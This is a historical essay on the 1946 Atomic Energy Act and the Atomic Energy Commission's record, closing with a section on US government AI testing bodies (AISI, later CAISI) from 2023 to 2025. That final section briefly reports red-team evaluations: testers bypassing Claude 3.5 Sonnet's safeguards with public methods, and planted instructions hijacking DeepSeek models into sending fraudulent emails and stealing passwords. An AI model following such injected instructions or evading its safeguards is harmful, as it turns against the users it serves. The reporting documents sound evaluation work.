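The patent rules closely followed Truman's letter. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and promised to compensate the patent holders. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to report it to the AEC or describe it in a patent application, usually within sixty days. The AEC could declare a patent on a civilian device "affected with the public interest". Its owner then had to let license holders use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

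### Restricted data

The Act's most unusual provision was its category of "restricted data". Officials normally decide which documents to classify, but the Act itself made a whole subject secret, including data that a private scientist might work out without government help. Lawyers later called this idea "born secret". Because the category also covered power production, a company interested in reactors would face the same secrecy rules as a weapons designer.

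The penalties depended on the offender's intent. Only people who intended to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. A person who meant to give a foreign nation an advantage, without intending to injure the United States, faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Someone who only had reason to believe that the data would be used in either way faced up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. Acquiring, tampering with or destroying restricted data with either intention carried the same penalties as disclosing it. The AEC could also ask a court for an order to prevent a violation.

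The act included some protections. Prosecutors could not bring a case under the secrecy section without the attorney general's express direction. Congress also told the AEC to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. But the legal test for releasing data was only whether publication would harm the common defense and security. The AEC did not have to weigh the harm of keeping something secret, and a cautious official could easily find some possible danger in publishing.

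Civilian control still affected secrecy, because the AEC, not the armed forces, had the power to release data. The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee about information on weapons, and the committee could appeal if it thought a release was dangerous. Scientists who wanted more openness at least had a civilian agency to persuade, but they had also wanted less information to be secret in the first place, and they largely failed to achieve that.

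### What Congress kept for itself

In the opening section of the Act, Congress admitted that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision. Congress therefore wanted enough current information to revise it, and relied mainly on the eighteen-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to get that information.

The Joint Committee's power went beyond its right to information. Every bill in either chamber that was mainly about atomic energy had to go to it, so the House Military Affairs Committee, which had handled both the May–Johnson and McMahon bills, would no longer have first claim on the subject. The Joint Committee could also hire experts and use the staff and facilities of government departments, so its members did not have to rely entirely on the AEC to explain the technology. McMahon became its first chairman.

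### The three plans compared

The table shows how the provisions changed between October 1945 and August 1946.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill as introduced, December 1945 | Act as passed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission; powerful administrator and deputy, who could be officers | Five full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time civilian commissioners; general manager with duties they assign |
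| Military voice | Officers allowed in the top posts; advisory board on military applications | No liaison committee and no special permission for officers to serve | An officer heads the Division of Military Application; liaison committee can appeal |
| Custody | Commission takes over plants and materials, possibly under an officer | Commission holds the weapons | Commission holds the weapons; president can transfer them to the armed forces |
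| Secrecy | Commission writes its own security rules; prison and large fines | Emphasis on spreading information | Restricted data secret by default; penalties up to death |
| Ownership | Commission controls materials, plants and patents | Commission owns fissionable material and must supply researchers | Commission owns fissionable material and nearly all plants; more discretion over supply |
| Reporting to Congress | Federal audit, with exemptions | No joint committee | Joint Committee with subpoena power; reports every January and July |

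The most striking changes between the second and third columns are in the military's say and in secrecy. They look like concessions made in exchange for civilian leadership, although the senators may never have explicitly bargained over them. This interpretation is strongest for the liaison committee. Once the armed forces had a reliable way to reach the president, a senator who worried about defense could accept a commission without military officers, and Vandenberg defended this arrangement against the House.

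The link is weaker for secrecy. The senators already agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, and the Canadian spy case would have pushed any atomic energy bill that spring toward stricter secrecy. They might well have written harsh penalties into a law that left the army in charge. The stricter rules probably made civilian control easier to accept by removing the objection that civilians would be careless, but they hurt the scientists and America's closest allies.

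### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and their governments expected to keep sharing in the results. The United States and Britain had set out terms for cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Roosevelt and Churchill went further in an agreement at Hyde Park, New York, in 1944. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement and were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

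The Act ended this cooperation without naming either ally. It prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against destructive use existed. The AEC could not distribute fissionable material to any foreign government. The penalties for giving restricted data to help "any foreign nation" applied even when that nation was an ally, so an American who passed on reactor data to help Britain could face prison.

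Congress included a way around these rules. A treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting part of the Act. Truman had wanted this provision for a future system of international control. It did not help Britain, because it covered only agreements made after the Act, not the wartime ones. The Quebec Agreement was also a deal between governments that the Senate had never seen.

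McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. By then Britain was developing its own nuclear weapons, partly because the Act had cut it off from American nuclear research. The two countries resumed sharing research after Congress changed the law in 1958.

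## The Atomic Energy Commission in practice, 1947–1977

The AEC ran American atomic energy until early 1975, and it fulfilled some of its supporters' hopes much better than others. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes Byron Miller's summary of those hopes. Many people saw civilian control as a simple choice of peace over war. Scientists wanted to escape arbitrary decisions by officers who did not understand their work, and some citizens doubted that the armed forces would respond to the public.

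Truman chose David Lilienthal as the first chairman. Lilienthal was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, and he wanted to give peaceful uses of the atom a high priority. In April 1947, however, he had to tell Truman that the country had only about 13 bombs, a number the written report had left blank. None was assembled, and there were no competent teams to assemble them. Truman was shocked. The Cold War was beginning, and for the next two decades military work took most of the AEC's money and attention.

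### Who held the bombs

The army handed its bombs to the AEC in the last weeks of 1946, and within a year military leaders were asking for them back. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them at all times. Lilienthal answered that only the president could change the arrangement. He also doubted that the military could rely on weapons its people had no experience storing or maintaining.

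The two sides argued the question at length in New Mexico in late May 1948. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, said the bombs were so complicated that highly skilled staff had to keep inspecting and testing them, work that also led to better designs. General Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's assistant, replied that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. In a memorandum he drafted, Nichols also argued for unity of command, with authority running straight from the president to the fighting units, because "two masters" over a single function would cause confusion.

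Bradbury's argument was bound to weaken as the military trained more technicians. But Nichols's point about experience did not require transferring the bombs to the military, since crews could practice on them under AEC supervision. The underlying disagreement was about whether the country wanted a second agency between the armed forces and the bomb.

James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, took the military's request for custody of atomic weapons to Truman on July 21, 1948. The Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin four weeks earlier, and Truman had ordered B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. Truman still refused. On July 24 he publicly called custody of the weapons a "proper function of the civil authorities". He later told Forrestal that his reasons were public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the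 existing system and the general state of the world. Forrestal said Truman had told him they might reexamine the issue after the fall elections, so politics may have influenced the timing.

Truman's refusal was the high point of civilian custody. Military technicians were already taking over the daily work of inspecting and maintaining the weapons, under AEC supervision. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 people and the armed forces had about 500. The AEC had too few staff to do this work alone and no plans for another arrangement. In March 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, called AEC custody "an empty concept".

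Early bombs had separate nuclear cores, so a president could have the AEC give the military the rest of the weapon and keep the core. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, asked to store bombs without cores in Britain so that aircraft would have to bring only the cores in an emergency. Truman agreed in July, and in April 1951 he also released a small number of cores. Dean had found out that the Joint Chiefs had gone directly to the president, but Truman had already decided by the time Dean reached the White House.

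| Date | President | Change in custody |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | Truman | Armed forces receive bombs without cores for storage in Britain, then on Guam and aircraft carriers |
| April 1951 | Truman | Armed forces receive their first cores, which go to Guam |
| September 1952 | Truman | Approves the principle that the Pentagon should hold all weapons overseas and as many at home as readiness requires |
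| June 1953 | Eisenhower | Releases cores to match the bombs on ships and at bases where the United States alone could decide to put them |
| December 1954 | Eisenhower | Approves spreading weapons among military bases in the United States as well as overseas |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower | Releases more weapons, but keeps those above 600 kilotons in AEC custody even at military bases |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower | Transfers the larger weapons that were already at military locations |
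| February 1967 | Johnson | Transfers all remaining finished weapons |

Eisenhower's 1955 rule put civilian AEC employees on bomber bases and warships to keep custody of the largest hydrogen bombs. This was impractical at sea, and Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson warned that a civilian on board could reveal to an enemy what weapons a ship carried. In 1956 the AEC began appointing military officers as its representatives on ships, and by February 1957 it was using them everywhere outside its own storage sites. Because officers could now hold hydrogen bombs on the AEC's behalf, civilian custody of these weapons was largely nominal.

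In April 1956, Eisenhower weakened the rule that the AEC could not release its bombs in an emergency without the president's specific approval. Under the new procedure, certain senior commanders could declare a defense emergency, and the AEC would automatically hand over every finished weapon it held. A 1960 revision moved this power up to the Joint Chiefs.

The long dispute over custody ended quietly after the weapons plan for 1965 and 1966 left the AEC with at most 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the stockpile. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC, proposed giving up custody of those as well, a change that would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. By then the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. Many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, where a separate civilian custodian would have slowed any response.

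### The hydrogen bomb and the stockpile

The AEC's scientific advisers made the most serious attempt to restrain the arms race. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials debated whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be far more powerful. The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised against it. The proposed design needed large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen, and making it would use reactors that were needed to produce plutonium for atomic bombs. Members also had moral objections to such a destructive weapon. Lilienthal agreed, but Commissioner Lewis Strauss, a banker and reserve admiral, campaigned for the bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the AEC to develop it.

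The advisers had good reason to doubt the design. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that it would not work. But in 1951 Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a new approach. In November 1952 the AEC tested a device in the Pacific that exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) puts this at more than 500 times the force of the first atomic test, in New Mexico.

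Meanwhile, the government was building many more factories for bomb material. In October 1950 Truman approved a $1.4 billion expansion. According to Anders and colleagues, that equaled the cost of everything the Manhattan Project had built. In January 1952 the National Security Council, the president's top committee on defense and foreign policy, approved another expansion, estimated to cost $4.9 billion.

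Civilians supplied much of the pressure to expand the weapons program. McMahon himself, as chairman of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC what it would cost to raise its capacity by 50, 100 or 150 percent. When the AEC resisted Teller's demand for a second weapons laboratory, he took his case to the Joint Committee and the Pentagon and won so many allies that the commissioners gave in. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952.

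The AEC also had little influence over how many bombs the military wanted. In 1949 Lilienthal considered the Pentagon's requirements arbitrary and saw no solid military or political analysis behind them. He hoped that the AEC and the State Department would help set them, but feared that the Pentagon would keep both out. Under a March 1953 agreement, the Pentagon set the specifications for weapons and the AEC developed and produced them.

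The U.S. Department of Defense gives the size of the stockpile at the end of each fiscal year. At two-year intervals, it grew as follows:

| Fiscal year | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1949 | 169 |
| 1951 | 438 |
| 1953 | 1,161 |
| 1955 | 2,280 |
| 1957 | 5,828 |
| 1959 | 12,305 |

The stockpile peaked in 1967, the year the AEC gave up its last finished weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency 2024* (2024) gives a total of 31,255 for that year, slightly below the Pentagon's older count of 31,723. Americans could not follow this growth as it happened. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, the Energy Department did not declassify the figures for 1945 to 1994 until 1994.

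The military had asked for even more. At congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the army's needs alone at 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. In June 1958 the Joint Chiefs recommended a national stockpile of 51,000 to 73,000 by 1968. The stockpile peaked well below that range, but this is weak evidence that the AEC restrained the military, because presidents approved the production plans and the officers disagreed among themselves. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at the same hearings that no major expansion of the AEC's factories was justified at the time.

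### Secrecy under civilians

Scientists had hoped that a civilian agency would be more open than the army. The AEC let reporters watch and film an explosion in Nevada in April 1952, but it also used its powers over information aggressively. In 1950 it objected to an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

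Secrecy could leave the public badly misinformed. In August 1953, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. The device was actually an atomic bomb boosted with some fusion fuel, but American scientists could not say so publicly.

The government also hid harm to citizens. In 1949 the AEC released radioactive iodine and xenon from its plant at Hanford, Washington, contaminating about 2,000 square kilometers, including three small towns. In an AEC study in Detroit, researchers gave radioactive iodine to 65 infants. Officials concealed most such incidents and experiments until 1993. The concealment clearly protected the AEC from criticism, but it is hard to see how it helped defend the country against a foreign enemy.

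#### The Oppenheimer hearing

The AEC's most famous security case was against Oppenheimer, who had led its scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee until 1952. Strauss, his opponent over the hydrogen bomb, became chairman of the AEC in 1953. That November William Borden, until recently the Joint Committee's chief staff member, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance to see secret information. Nichols, who had argued for military custody in 1948 and was now the AEC's general manager, signed the charges. They cited Oppenheimer's past communist associations, many of which the government had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

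A three-member board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. It found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld this result 4–1 in June, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

Secrecy made it harder to judge the charges fairly. Outsiders did not know the technical reasons for the advice against the hydrogen bomb, and some accounts in the 1950s wrongly portrayed Oppenheimer as obstructing it for political reasons. The hearing also gave other scientists a reason to be careful about what they told the government. Opponents of the May–Johnson bill had expected this kind of treatment from the army, but civilian control gave an unpopular adviser little protection. Although Nichols and Strauss had military backgrounds, they held civilian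 posts, and a majority of the commissioners supported them.

#### The *Progressive* case

The secrecy rules outlasted the AEC. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the activist Howard Morland had compiled from public sources. The Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, sued to stop publication. It argued that the article contained restricted data, which was "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created.

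Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication in March 1979. He closed some of the hearings to anyone without a security clearance. Morland and the editors refused to apply for clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could say and write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell them what happened in the closed hearings.

The government dropped the case during the appeal, after others had published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government could constitutionally keep a private citizen's own conclusions secret. This makes the case weak evidence of the doctrine's legal reach, though it is good evidence of how far officials thought the doctrine extended.

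### Congress as watchdog and ally

The Joint Committee became one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) describes how its members met in closed session and wrote the bills that shaped atomic energy policy. They could also intervene before the government acted. From 1954, agreements to cooperate with other countries on atomic energy could not take effect until the committee had had them for 30 days. In 1958 Congress extended this period to 60 days for military agreements and allowed the House and Senate to block them by a joint vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such votes to overrule the executive.

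The committee was most effective as a watchdog when it examined the military. In 1954 Congress required the Pentagon, like the AEC, to keep the committee fully and currently informed. Late in 1960 a group of members led by Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe, which the law prohibited any foreign government from possessing. The group found other NATO members' aircraft and missiles on alert with American nuclear weapons already attached. American guards were present, but the group seriously doubted that their presence satisfied the law. When the alert began, the Pentagon had not told the committee.

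Holifield's group recommended putting a permissive action link, a lock that blocks the use of a weapon without a code, on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The new president, John F. Kennedy, was already reconsidering defense policy. The U.S. Department of Defense judged that the military had won custody of the weapons but was about to lose the larger fight for control of them, and that the group's report may have been decisive. This account is more convincing because the committee had harshly criticized the department, so Pentagon officials had no obvious reason to flatter it.

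The committee rarely questioned the growth of the atomic program itself. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement", but the committee pressed for more nuclear material and a larger arsenal whichever party was in charge. Some members served for decades. Holifield served from 1946 until December 1974, and Melvin Price of Illinois from 1946 until the committee's last years. Long service gave them expertise that few others in Congress could match, but also a personal stake in the program's success.

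Other legislators could not easily challenge the committee because it had exclusive control of atomic energy bills and worked largely in secret. When President Richard Nixon's advisers planned an environmental agency in 1970, the committee was the plan's main opponent. The advisers reduced its resistance by offering to limit the new agency's authority over radiation to setting standards outside nuclear power plants, which left the AEC in charge inside them.

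### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

President Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954, after the House passed it by 231–154 and the Senate by 57–28. The law allowed private companies to build and own reactors under AEC licenses and to see restricted data they needed for nuclear power. It also restored some of the patent rights that Congress had abolished in 1946 and permitted more exchange of information with other countries, which supported Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for spreading peaceful uses of atomic energy. Holifield and Price dissented, warning among other things that the military would "steadily seek increasing control" over the weapons program.

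Electric companies were slow to take the opportunity because coal was still cheap. The AEC therefore had to help create the industry it was supposed to regulate. It supported research and encouraged companies to build reactors, then decided whether those reactors were safe enough to license. Strict safety rules could raise costs and delay construction, so regulating reactors well could make it harder to promote them.

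The AEC faced a similar conflict in uranium mining. It was the only legal buyer of American uranium ore from 1947 through 1966, and it encouraged production by providing geological information, building roads and guaranteeing prices. Yet the government claimed it had no duty to regulate safety in mines it did not operate. A 1995 congressional report found that the government had failed to require ventilation against radioactive gas or to warn miners adequately of the danger. The AEC also conducted nuclear tests while reassuring the public about fallout, and by the early 1960s many people blamed it for illness near the test sites.

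Critics in the 1960s argued that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, power plant location and the environment were too weak. In 1970 the AEC had to prepare an environmental impact statement for a planned nuclear explosion in Colorado. Its officials remained optimistic about the industry and predicted in 1973 that the United States would need a thousand reactors by the end of the century. Orders for new reactors fell sharply soon afterward.

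By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Supporters stood to benefit because the public was more likely to trust safety decisions from an agency that did not also promote the technology. Congress abolished the AEC that year. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on January 19, 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons production, and the Department of Energy absorbed it in 1977.

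Soon after the AEC was abolished, Congress gave most of the Joint Committee's responsibility for civilian nuclear power to other committees, and it abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks later proposed the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. However, the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) notes that none of the main reform measures in Congress that fall included such a committee.

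The AEC's most damaging institutional fault was that it both promoted the nuclear industry and regulated its safety. This conflict had little to do with the choice between civilian and military control, since an army agency with both jobs would have had the same problem.

### What civilian control achieved

Defenders of civilian control can point first to the early years of custody. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, the military could not use the bombs until the president ordered a separate agency to release them. The chain of command was already supposed to prevent unauthorized use, but it depended on officers obeying orders. Separate custody gave Truman a practical safeguard, because a hasty or disobedient commander would not have had a bomb to use.

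A practice alert in June 1955 showed that separate custody could seriously delay the transfer of weapons to the military, at a time when the Soviet Union could attack with nuclear weapons. Presidents gradually gave up separate custody as they came to see delay as the greater danger. This does not show that Truman was wrong to keep it in 1948, when the stockpile was small and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

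Defenders also argue that a civilian agency made commercial nuclear power and public regulation possible, which is probably too strong a claim. The navy's reactor program, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, led the development of the first large American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the Army Corps of Engineers had long built and run dams that served civilians. But a civilian agency was easier for companies and foreign governments to deal with, and Congress could later separate the agency's regulators from its promoters without taking apart the defense department.

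There is some evidence that AEC officials were more careful than the military about nuclear tests. In the autumn of 1951 the armed forces brought 5,000 soldiers to Nevada to train for atomic warfare. Anders and colleagues report that military planners devised some of their experiments so hastily that the AEC's test manager wanted his agency to take complete control of future tests. The military kept control of its experiments and eventually took responsibility for protecting its soldiers from radiation. But the releases at Hanford show that the AEC could be reckless too.

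Nobody can say how much better or worse a military program would have been, because the United States never tried one after 1946. The armed forces would almost certainly have held the bombs from the beginning. The stockpile would probably have grown very large anyway, since presidents and the Joint Committee wanted it to. It is much harder to guess the effect on commercial nuclear power, or on a crisis like Berlin, when Truman would have had to rely entirely on his officers to follow orders.

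## A civilian center for testing AI, 2023–2025

President Joe Biden put a civilian department in charge of the federal government's early work on testing frontier AI. In an executive order of October 30, 2023, he told the secretary of commerce to develop ways to test the most capable models and to collect information from the companies building them (Federal Register, 2023). Unlike the atomic program, which the army was already running in 1945, this work did not have to be taken from another department.

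The dangers Biden named were largely matters of national security. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate the discovery and use of software flaws, or escape human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards.

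Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to make companies report to the Commerce Department. They had to disclose their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies did not need the government's permission to release such a model.

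### Why a standards agency

The Commerce Department announced on November 1, 2023 that it would create an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). According to NIST, Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany.

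In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, which announced the institute's strategy, listed the lack of standard metrics and the weakness of existing test methods among the problems to solve. Officials could hardly set a sensible limit on a model's hacking ability before anyone knew how to measure it. In July 2024, NIST released draft guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful models.

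NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency". It can publish a test and report a score, but it cannot demand a model from a company or block a release. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a sample contract for a separate AI testing program, also rules out using that program for oversight or certification. Companies probably find it easier to show an unfinished product to an agency that cannot punish them, but this leaves the agency dependent on their cooperation.

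### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The institute secured that cooperation on August 29, 2024, from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies to research ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but FedScoop noted that the new agreements went further because they let the government review the models.

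The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no standard that a model had to meet. Either company could therefore have withheld a model, released it before the testers finished or ignored their advice without breaking the law.

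SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". California was considering an AI safety law at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Federal testing without penalties may have looked more attractive than state rules that would impose them.

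The first published results covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how American and British government testers evaluated it for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out on October 22, 2024. They tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking skill, its ability to write software and improve other AI systems, and its safeguards. In the American team's tests, the model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. The team also got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available methods.

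Anthropic released the model anyway, as it was free to do. The testers cautioned that developers have other defenses against misuse, so the safeguard results could not show how dangerous the model was. They called all their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. They published a summary in November, but the British institute withheld its biology results, an example of how civilian testers, too, sometimes keep dangerous information secret. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 model followed in December (NIST (2024)).

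### The division of labor in 2024

The Energy and Commerce departments had meanwhile agreed to divide the testing. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which the last signatory signed on August 22, Energy would lead all nuclear and radiological tests. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for other dangers, including loss of control over AI systems. Commerce's small civilian institute would also negotiate access to companies' models for both departments, even though Energy had far more computing power, including four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and staff who could work with nuclear secrets.

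On October 24, 2024, Biden extended this arrangement to the rest of the government in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. The table lists the assignments.

| Work | Who leads | Part played by others |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI developers about voluntary safety testing | AI Safety Institute | Other agencies send warnings about a dangerous model through the institute |
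| Unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous behavior | AI Safety Institute | Relevant agencies coordinate with it |
| Classified tests for hacking | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Institute coordinates |
| Nuclear and radiological tests, classified or not | Energy Department, mainly through the agency that maintains US warheads | Institute and NSA work closely with it |
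| Classified tests for biological and chemical weapons | No single leader | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them, in consultation with the defense department |
| Checking AI for the government's own national security uses | Each agency that wants to use it | Outside the institute's duties |

Testing is split by classification for practical reasons. Testers who use only public hacking puzzles may miss a danger that the NSA would recognize from its knowledge of real attacks. But the NSA cannot publish a test that would reveal how those attacks work, and a company's engineers may lack the clearances to read the results. Testing AI for nuclear risks raises a further legal problem because it can involve restricted data, a category Congress created in 1946. Biden's memorandum provided for tests using such data and told the Energy Department to recommend any steps needed to protect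 it under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

Biden required every agency that tested AI for safety to send the institute the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser, on its findings and on how well developers had fixed the problems. The 1946 Act had required a similar report to Congress, but Biden did not.

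The agencies formally began working together on November 20, 2024, in a group chaired by the institute and called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among the founding members the defense department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and carry out joint exercises on subjects including conventional warfare. Defense officials thus sat in a group with a civilian chair, but they had less need of a right of appeal like the Military Liaison Committee's, because the companies took part voluntarily and there were few binding decisions to contest.

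### From AISI to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation removed the instruction to make companies report on their models. The institute was also vulnerable because no statute established it. MeriTalk reported in November 2024 that Congress was working to write the institute into law, but it had not done so by the time Biden left office.

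Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center and keeps it inside NIST as the industry's main contact in the government.

| Task from June 2025 | Change from the institute's earlier work |
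|---|---|
| Develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards | Continues NIST's usual work, with "security" in place of the broader "safety" |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Keeps the central role of 2024 but concentrates on "demonstrable risks" |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Makes comparison with rivals a main task |
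| Look for security flaws, hidden access and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Adds a specific search for deliberate sabotage |
| Develop tests and evaluate models with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Continues the cooperation of 2024 |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards | Replaces an earlier emphasis on working with allied institutes |

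Lutnick gave three examples of demonstrable risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. All three were already on Biden's list. Lutnick left out autonomous behavior, as well as the harms to privacy and civil rights that Biden had told the institute to consider where appropriate. The word "demonstrable" probably signals a preference for dangers that testers can observe today over forecasts about future systems. But he introduced his examples with "such as", so the center could still test for loss of control if it had evidence of a problem.

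Secretary Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", though the office had never had the power to regulate. He promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised to hold commercial AI to national security standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

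The center's later work mostly supports Carson's reading. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published that September, described giving both governments' testers access at several stages of a model's development, rather than for a single check before release. According to NIST (2025), the center's research also led OpenAI and Anthropic to make specific security improvements. The center could change a company's product without any power to compel changes, at least when the company agreed that something needed fixing.

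### A public evaluation

The center's new interest in foreign rivals led to its most detailed public work of 2025, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such studies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

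The testers examined several different things:

- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** The testers planted malicious instructions in the material that models read while carrying out tasks for a user. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow them. In a simulated environment, hijacked models sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.
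- **Safeguards.** When the testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates", but the center's published scores show a large American lead in hacking and a small or absent one in some other fields. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a study of another Chinese model that December, also reports results for DeepSeek. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 36.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6 percent. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored 89.0 and 89.8 percent. DeepSeek beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, at repairing software, and Kimi narrowly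 beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition.

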